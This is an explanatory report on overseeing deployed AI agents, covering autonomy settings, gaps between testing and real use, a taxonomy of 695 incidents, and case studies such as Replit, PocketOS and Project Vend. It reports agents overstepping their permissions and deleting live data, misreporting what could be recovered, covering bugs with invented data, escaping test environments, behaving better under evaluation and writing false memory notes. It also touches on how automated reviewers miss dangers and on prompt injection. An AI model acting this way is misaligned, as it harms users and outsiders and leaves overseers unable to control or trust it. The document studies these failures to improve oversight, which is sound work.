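# How operational experience with deployed AI agents informs oversight design

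## What is human oversight of an AI agent, and what counts as operational experience?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on files, accounts, websites or other systems. An agent asked to "find out why the checkout page crashes and fix it" opens files, runs programs and changes code until it finishes the job or gets stuck. A chatbot answers a question and leaves any further action to the person who asked.

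Human oversight of an AI agent covers the ways people limit, watch, approve, stop, correct and review what it does. Much of this work falls to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user who wants the job done often also has to judge whether each step is safe.

Operational experience is what people learn from agents doing real work with real permissions, rather than from staged tests. Oversight designers need it because agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail.

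### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can act only through the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a way to read a file, run a command or send a message. When the model's output calls for a tool, the harness runs that tool and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. It also uses "action space" for everything within the agent's reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

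An agent's tools determine what kinds of action it can take, and its permissions limit what those actions can affect. A tool that sends commands to a database can do little damage with a read-only password but a great deal with an administrator's. Whoever deploys the agent chooses both the tools and the permissions, so two companies can run the same model and face quite different risks.

### One bug fix, from request to release

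Suppose an online shop crashes when a customer enters a discount code twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. Such repairs are common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code, classified about 400,000 sessions for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and 26% consisted of fixing something broken.

Developers can first exercise oversight before the agent starts, by deciding which folders it can open, whether it works on the live database or a copy, and whether it can reach the internet. They can also write standing rules, such as that the agent may always run the tests and may never publish code. The request itself can carry limits ("leave the payment module alone"), but these are weaker because the model may not follow an instruction, whereas it cannot use a password it does not have. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026),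 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a case in which the permissions were too broad for the job. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was supposed to repair a bug but worked with an engineer's broad permissions. These let it skip the usual approval by two people before a change to live systems, and it knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Next the agent reads the code and, if the developer wants one, presents a plan, which the developer can accept, amend or reject. The agent then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits again. Under the strictest setting, it shows an approval prompt before each action, and a person must permit the action before it goes ahead. In the sessions Anthropic studied, each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. A typical session had about four instructions, so approving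 every step of one bug fix could mean some forty decisions. The developer can instead hand those checks to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

While the agent runs, the developer can watch and interrupt it. The agent can also stop on its own to ask for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and that people most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

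Once the tests pass, the agent usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody has to accept before they join the shared code. The developer or a colleague reads it. Releasing the fix to the live shop is a separate decision. After release, people can still watch the error logs, undo the change, or read the transcript, the stored record of the agent's instructions, messages and actions in that run. A pull request shows the changed code but not a message the agent sent or a table it deleted while working, and for some actions a review at the end comes too late to help.

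### Autonomy as a setting

For oversight, autonomy means how much an agent completes between points of human involvement. The deployer sets it by switching the controls in the bug-fix example on or off. It differs from capability, which is what the model could do if left alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations, because the configuration determines what a person can know, see, stop and undo.

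In Claude Code, the oversight setting can change substantially while the model stays the same. Early in 2026, its default was to ask the user before each action. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans would default to an automated reviewer instead. Users could still choose manual approval or a mode that skips the permission checks altogether. The setting can also change within a session, because the software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

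Researchers can vary autonomy in the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and travel. One group allowed or denied each action. Another let the assistant take any action it judged to fit the request and check with them only when it was unsure. A third wrote standing rules beforehand. All the groups saw the same descriptions of the same actions.

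The idea of grading automation by who decides is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the human agrees. One level higher, the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the human.

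Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this in 2000 by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that a system can have a different level of automation for each. In the bug fix, few developers would mind if the agent searched the code unsupervised, but many would want a say before it changes the live shop. A single autonomy score for the whole agent would hide that difference.

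For AI agents, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels and named each after the part left to the user. Applied to the bug fix, they look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the bug fix runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer directs each step and the agent acts on command. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Developer and agent plan and edit together, and the developer can take over at any point. |
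| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the developer's knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only when it fails, meets a high-risk step or needs permission. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The developer can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch. |

Other scales label the machine's role instead of the human's. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it. The older research applies only partly to AI agents. Wang and colleagues note that it concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas many people now supervising agents are ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in plain language.

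### What agents do, and for how long

Software is still the main use of agents, making up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public interface in early 2026. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percentage points, though the mix has broadened since. OpenAI reported in *How agents are transforming work* (2026) that the number of individual users of its agent Codex who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. Statements about how long agents work tend to mix two measures, the time a person would need for the task and the time the agent runs. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI used the first measure. It estimated that agents working for its own researchers completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and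 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), relayed the company's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Measured by the time the agent runs, most work is short. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and only about one in a thousand passed 45 minutes. Some runs are much longer. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), the developer Blahunka timed a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, with a "manager" agent approving the plans, though the model was working for only 26% of that time.

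### Tests, internal use and customer use

Evidence about agents comes from staged tests, from companies' use of their own agents, and from customers' use of them. Publications often mix these. To justify its new default, Anthropic cited a study with 1,053 paid testers, actions that the automated reviewer had blocked among Anthropic's own staff, and sessions from customers' accounts. Each supports a different kind of conclusion. (Anthropic also sells the product, as does OpenAI, so the choice of what to measure and publish lies with an interested party.)

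In the tester study, one approval prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only a staged test could ensure that every tester met a hazard, that the researchers knew the right answer, and that nothing harmful ran. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, so the study doesn't measure how carefully they would guard their employer's database.

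Tests also cover only the situations their designers thought of, and Mitchell and colleagues add that testing long chains of actions costs too much for most deployers to cover them reliably. Success in a test does not always carry over to work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) followed earlier work in which the same researchers showed that a language model could perform key steps of certain engineering tasks. When developers at a company tried an agent on such work over two days, they did not benefit from that ability. The trial was short and the developers were still learning the tool, so the result is better evidence that a gap between test and use exists than of how large it will remain.

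The same gap appears in figures on autonomy. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle, but acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure describes task difficulty in an idealised setting where mistakes have no consequences, while the Claude Code figure is running time in real work, where users interrupt and the agent pauses to ask questions.

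Agents used inside a company work on real systems with real permissions, and investigators can study whole runs and question the colleague who started them. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated reviewer blocked it. This was a near miss, an event that would have been an incident without intervention, and nobody had staged the upload failure that led to it. Internal records can also show how much help agents still need. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

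These findings may not apply elsewhere, because the people involved work at the company that builds the agent, and few customers resemble them. By mid-August, for example, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. Anthropic described three actions that its reviewer blocked but did not say how many harmful actions the reviewer let through in internal use, so the examples show that it can catch serious mistakes but not how often it misses them.

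Customer use covers by far the widest range of tasks, but the model's maker sees only part of it. For its February study, Anthropic could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Thousands of other businesses use its public interface, but there the company could examine only isolated tool calls, nearly a million of them, and could not join them into sessions. It could not tell whether a financial trade that an agent ordered went through, or whether a person later checked the work. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading it.

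Public reports fill some of the gap. Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy from 695 of them. Such reports cover harms that no supplier's records would show, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. The researchers also excluded events that caused no actual failure or harm, so the collection contains few near misses.

For deployed agents, an incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or took a consequential action that nobody had authorised. If an agent deletes a simulated company's database during a test, that is not an incident, because no one lost any data and the tester may have set up the situation to provoke the deletion. The test shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so at a customer's site or whether the customer's permissions would allow it.

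Tests can be hard to distinguish from real use. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its customer traffic are really evaluations. Tests can also affect systems outside the test environment. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Any damage outside the test is real, but such escapes are mainly evidence of how well a developer contains its tests, and much less of how well customers supervise the agents they use.

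## Which failures appear in use that tests before release miss?

When people say that an agent failure appears "only" in deployment, they may be describing any of three situations. The failure may depend on something the test left out, such as a working password or a stranger's account. It may be so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably not produce it. Or a test may have produced it without anyone noticing. A more realistic test can include what was missing, and more runs can turn up a rare failure, but neither helps if nobody recognises the failure in the results.

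### Failures that need real permissions or other people

Most tests use a simulated environment, where emails reach nobody and the database belongs to an invented company. In real use, an agent can affect people who have nothing to do with its task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent said it could not restore the member's place. A test could include a mock waiting list, but the designer would first have to recognize that the agent might harm other members.

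Some failures also require a person to react to the agent. In another of their cases, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its task was to contribute code, and a test of that task would probably have ended at the rejection.

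Unlike test permissions, real permissions also pile up over the years. A working developer's laptop holds old passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that let a program log in). The developer may no longer know what each of them allows, whereas the designer of a test decides what each password allows.

Failures that involve real outsiders can also appear in tests if the test has a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.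 Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. A test environment without internet access would have hidden these failures, but one with access puts outsiders at risk without their consent.

### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Suppose that each run of an agent has the same small probability p of a particular failure, and that one run does not affect another. A single run then avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and n runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n runs is therefore

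1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, a developer who carries out 1,000 test runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then start a million runs a day, the same failure will happen an average of ten times a day.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 test runs | In 10,000 | In 100,000 | Average failures per day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
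| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 1 |

A developer needs roughly 3/p test runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate p at least once, which is 300,000 runs for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. By the same rule, 1,000 runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. An agent with a rate just below that would still fail almost 3,000 times a day at a million runs a day.

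In July 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of its past cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about 1 run in 23,500, so 1,000 such runs would have had about a 4% chance of including a break-in. The estimate is rough, because four of the six runs affected the same organisation and were probably not independent. The rate also depended on a faulty set-up. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

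Rates from monitoring ordinary work are similarly low. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one model response, and an agent's run usually contains many, so the rates per run could be higher.

The formula also assumes that p is the same in the test as in use, which is rarely true. Test designers often raise p on purpose. In one of the tests that hugobowne summarises, researchers supplied the beginning of the model's output, and Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40–48% of cases, compared with 18–25% for Mythos Preview. Developers can use such a test to compare two models without a million runs, but not to estimate how often customers will get into the same situation.

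The probability of a failure can also be lower in a test than in use. Upstox reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when its reasoning indicated that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it had hidden important problems from the company. But if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, repeating the test will not correct the estimate.

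### Failures that tests showed and nobody recognised

The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July happened during cybersecurity evaluations, without any customer involvement, and the earliest dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic discovered them by reviewing stored transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape by its own models. Models are supposed to break into things in cybersecurity tests, so an intrusion in the transcript may not have looked out of place.

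### What 695 published incidents contain

Public reports are another way to find out what tests miss. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

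The researchers then checked each candidate against the news reports behind it and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of those excluded, 135 did not concern a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. When the researchers screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, 23 qualified. This suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents across the two collections, though all 23 fitted the researchers' existing categories.

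To build those categories, two of the researchers briefly described what had broken down in each of 200 incidents, then grouped the descriptions into failure modes. The team revised these over more than 16 rounds, ending with 12. The modes fall into three stages, which the researchers adapted from older guidelines for human-AI interaction: "during interaction," "when wrong," and "over time."

The researchers also coded the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in every contribution the agent made, or high if the agent led and the user delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to check that they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance) was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

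There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. Many in the first group involve chatbots and voice assistants that do little on their own. They serve as a baseline for seeing how the same breakdown changes when the system does more. One incident can count under several failure modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low / high | Typical form at low autonomy | What changes as autonomy rises |
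|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 / 25 | A chatbot misleads the person talking to it about what it is. | Wider audiences mistake the agent for a person, or take its output as a company's official word. |
| | Unclear provenance | 184 / 40 | One piece of content carries a false source. | The agent gathers and transforms material in steps that nobody sees, so users cannot trace it. |
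| | Limited visibility | 19 / 19 | The user misses one action or setting. | The user cannot follow a whole course of work, including instructions still waiting to run. |
| | Insufficient control | 45 / 36 | Corrections during the exchange have no effect. | Users have to set limits beforehand, which the agent may not follow, or switch everything off. |
| | Boundary violation | 170 / 91 | One output goes beyond the request. | The agent takes actions nobody requested, or affects people and systems outside the task. |
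| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 / 38 | Someone relies on a faulty output that looks correct. | The agent builds further steps on its own error. |
| | No timely intervention | 6 / 54 | The output reaches its audience immediately. | There are steps at which someone could intervene, but they pass too quickly or without a pause. |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 / 17 | The system repeats what the user objected to. | The agent goes on acting while people try to stop it. |
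| | No effective repair | 22 / 20 | A false statement returns after a correction, or nobody will correct it. | The action destroys what people would need to reverse it, or harms outsiders. |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 / 13 | The system adapts to past exchanges in unwanted ways. | A series of decisions leads away from the goal. |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 / 28 | Access outlasts the permission for it and exposes data. | The agent carries a person's authority into decisions that person never made. |
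| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 / 5 | People rely on a chatbot emotionally. | People stop supervising a system that has worked well. |

Higher autonomy mostly means that the user sees less while the agent works and that the agent can act on a misunderstanding. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been allowed to report what it found, it would have returned a list.

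Failures at low autonomy usually produce bad text, but at high autonomy the agent has often already changed something. Lovable, a tool that builds apps from descriptions, generated a login check with reversed logic that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. An OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta alignment director's emails and did not halt when she sent stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

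Problems that build up over time are the hardest to reproduce in a short test. A Claude agent running an office vending business drifted away from its profit goal over three weeks, and Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's access to carry out a decision the engineer had not made. People's reliance on a system also grows slowly. One Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

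The table counts published reports, not how often each failure occurs. These reports probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later part of a ten-year period, so differences between the two groups partly reflect newer products. Wang and colleagues note that the direction of the "no timely intervention" result (54 high-autonomy cases out of 60) fits their explanation, but they draw no conclusion about frequency.

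The individual cases are more informative than the counts because they show what many tests do not measure. In many of them, the agent misread an ordinary request, with no attacker or dangerous instruction involved, and the user had no chance to catch the error. Safety benchmarks generally hold the user's role fixed and score whether the model behaved safely, so a good score is little evidence of whether a user can see which files an agent is deleting or recover them. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and task the same while varying the set-up, and asking each time what the user could have seen, stopped and undone.

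### Four reasons an agent takes a harmful action

The 12 modes sort failures by what went wrong between people and agents, but they don't explain why the agent took the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes, with examples from an internal log of incidents involving the company's staff.

The first cause is overstepping, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The agent pursues the right goal but does more than the user authorised. In one log entry, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. The log also records an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Overstepping is hard to detect because each step looks like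 sensible problem-solving.

An agent can also misjudge what an action affects. It may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or a colleague's work as its own. One user at Anthropic wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on the company's computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Fortune (2026) reported a more damaging case, in which an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small error in the laptop's set-up, the agent mistook the live site for duplicates that were safe to delete, and erased it along with a database holding years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover the data.

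A third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user. None of the log entries that Anthropic published involves prompt injection, but the Carnegie Mellon collection contains a closely related case, in which a request phrased as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Test designers can study this cause before release better than most other causes because they can write their own attacks, at least for the tricks they know.

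The last possibility is that the model has a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it checks each model for it before release. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, but that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. In case studies of staged scenarios from summer 2026, Anthropic described models that went against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human co-worker. Tests have found more of this behaviour than use has, and it remains uncertain whether it will appear in ordinary work.

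### Why vague consent is hard to reproduce in a test

In one entry in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches are only on the user's machine, while others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

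A test of this situation needs a right answer, so its designer has to decide what the user wanted, which the real user may not have thought about. Changing the request to "delete my old local branches" would remove the vagueness that caused the trouble. If the designer keeps the original words, the right answer is only the designer's interpretation, and a model that deletes the shared branches may have interpreted them differently. The proper interpretation also depends on facts outside the request, such as whether colleagues still need the branches, whether the team routinely deletes finished work, and what the user said an hour earlier. The designer would have to invent these facts, and would tend to choose ones that make the answer clear.

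Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its automated reviewer. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but treated something in the session as permission for it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which does not mention overwriting the code's shared history. In other sessions, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

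Real examples are also slow to collect. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 1,000 invented data thefts but only 52 real cases of overstepping, because each real case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in an actual session and a person or a later check to notice it. The reviewer missed a larger share of the real cases. Data theft and overstepping are different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to rely on invented attacks alone. The 52 cases also exclude any oversteps that went unnoticed.

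### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with an agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. SaaStr later published its own account, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives dates from Lemkin's daily posts.

On 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He had also told it to observe a code freeze and change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results, and then ran commands that wiped 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin announced the loss on 18 July. The agent falsely told him that it had destroyed every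 version of the database and that nobody could restore it. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and SaaStr did get its data back.

The agent's permission to edit test data also let it erase customer data, because the app used a single database for both development and real use. SaaStr had not realised this. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. Replit did have an undo feature, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, and its false answer about the feature nearly kept Lemkin from using it.

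Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised on 20 July to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The company also gave the agent its documentation and announced a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. Under Replit's current rules, the agent edits the development database, and a published app uses a separate live one. However, when a user publishes, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables, so a bad deletion could still reach live data.

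A test before release could have covered part of this incident. A designer could tell the agent to change nothing, give it an empty query result and check whether it alters the database. One incident does not show how often the agent broke such instructions, and if it rarely did, a small test might still have missed the problem. A test of the model alone would also not have shown that customers were unknowingly letting the agent work on their live data.

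### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published a first-hand account about thirty hours later. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane describes these steps:

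1. The agent found that some login details did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion command, and Railway's programming interface carried it out without asking for confirmation.
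5. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups. The newest other backup that PocketOS could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, according to an interview with Crane in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The next morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

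When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which may be inaccurate because the model wrote it after the event. If it is accurate, the case combines two of Anthropic's causes: the agent overstepped by using a token nobody had given it for this purpose, and it was mistaken about what the deletion would affect.

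Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Crane also feared that three months of data had gone. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and later recovered the database in full, though PocketOS and its customers suffered a serious disruption.

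The loss was possible because the agent could read a file containing a token with access to the whole account. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and nothing confined an agent working in staging to staging. The written safety rules did not make up for these missing limits. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git" commands, which act on the history of code, so it did not cover a request to delete storage. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the interface.

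Tests had already revealed part of the danger. Anthropic had described overeager behaviour in its published evaluation of Opus 4.6, and in February NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that the company's models had taken risky actions without permission in coding tasks. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane, "We have evals for this." Cooper did not say which tests he meant, but Abdelwahab mentions a set that Railway runs on its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. Those tests would not have covered another company's agent sending commands directly to Railway with a token from a customer's files.

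## What did long trials of agents running small businesses show?

Some agent failures take weeks to develop, unlike the PocketOS agent's deletion of a database in nine seconds. The fullest account of these slower failures comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic had an agent run a small shop, examined what went wrong, changed the set-up and ran the shop again. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI agents and, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, sells mainly to AI labs. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Project Vend moved the task into an office with real customers.

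### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month of trading at the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It could research products on the web, choose the stock, set prices and chat on Slack with customers, all of them Anthropic employees. It could also request restocking for an hourly fee and email wholesalers, though its emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Claudius also had a tool for writing notes to consult later, because a month of messages was more text than the model could process at once.

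The shop lost money. Its steepest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed. Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

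Employees also tried to make Claudius misbehave in more serious ways, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. They found it much easier to talk Claudius into discount codes. It issued many, and let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

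The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after writing in its notes about a meeting, which never took place, where security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or why it ended. The false note matters for oversight because the notes served as the agent's memory, and a supervisor might also have relied on them to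 find out what had happened.

### What changed in phase two, and what helped

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), published that December, covers several more months of trading, during which the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claudius gained a web browser but still had no way to pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation. It did make these changes:

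| Change | Problem it addressed | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Limits of the older model | Better trading overall, with no separate figure |
| Stock list that always shows what each item cost | Sales below cost | Fewer loss-making weeks, in combination with the other changes |
| Required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Low prices and hopeful delivery dates | Higher prices, longer waits and more realistic quotes |
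| Payment links, so customers could pay before an order | Customers who might not pay | No separate figure |
| A "CEO" agent that set targets and ruled on financial requests | Discounts and free items | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but more refunds and store credit |
| A second agent to design and sell merchandise | One agent doing every job | Decent profits on many products |
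| More forceful instructions | Unwise discounts and off-topic conversations | Fewer problems, though employees were also asking for fewer deals |

By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and did not run a second shop under the old arrangements for comparison. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic ranked the required checks among its most effective changes, which is plausible because Claudius had been quoting prices before looking up costs, and the checks dealt directly with that known error. But the checks also depended on the new research tools and might have achieved less without them.

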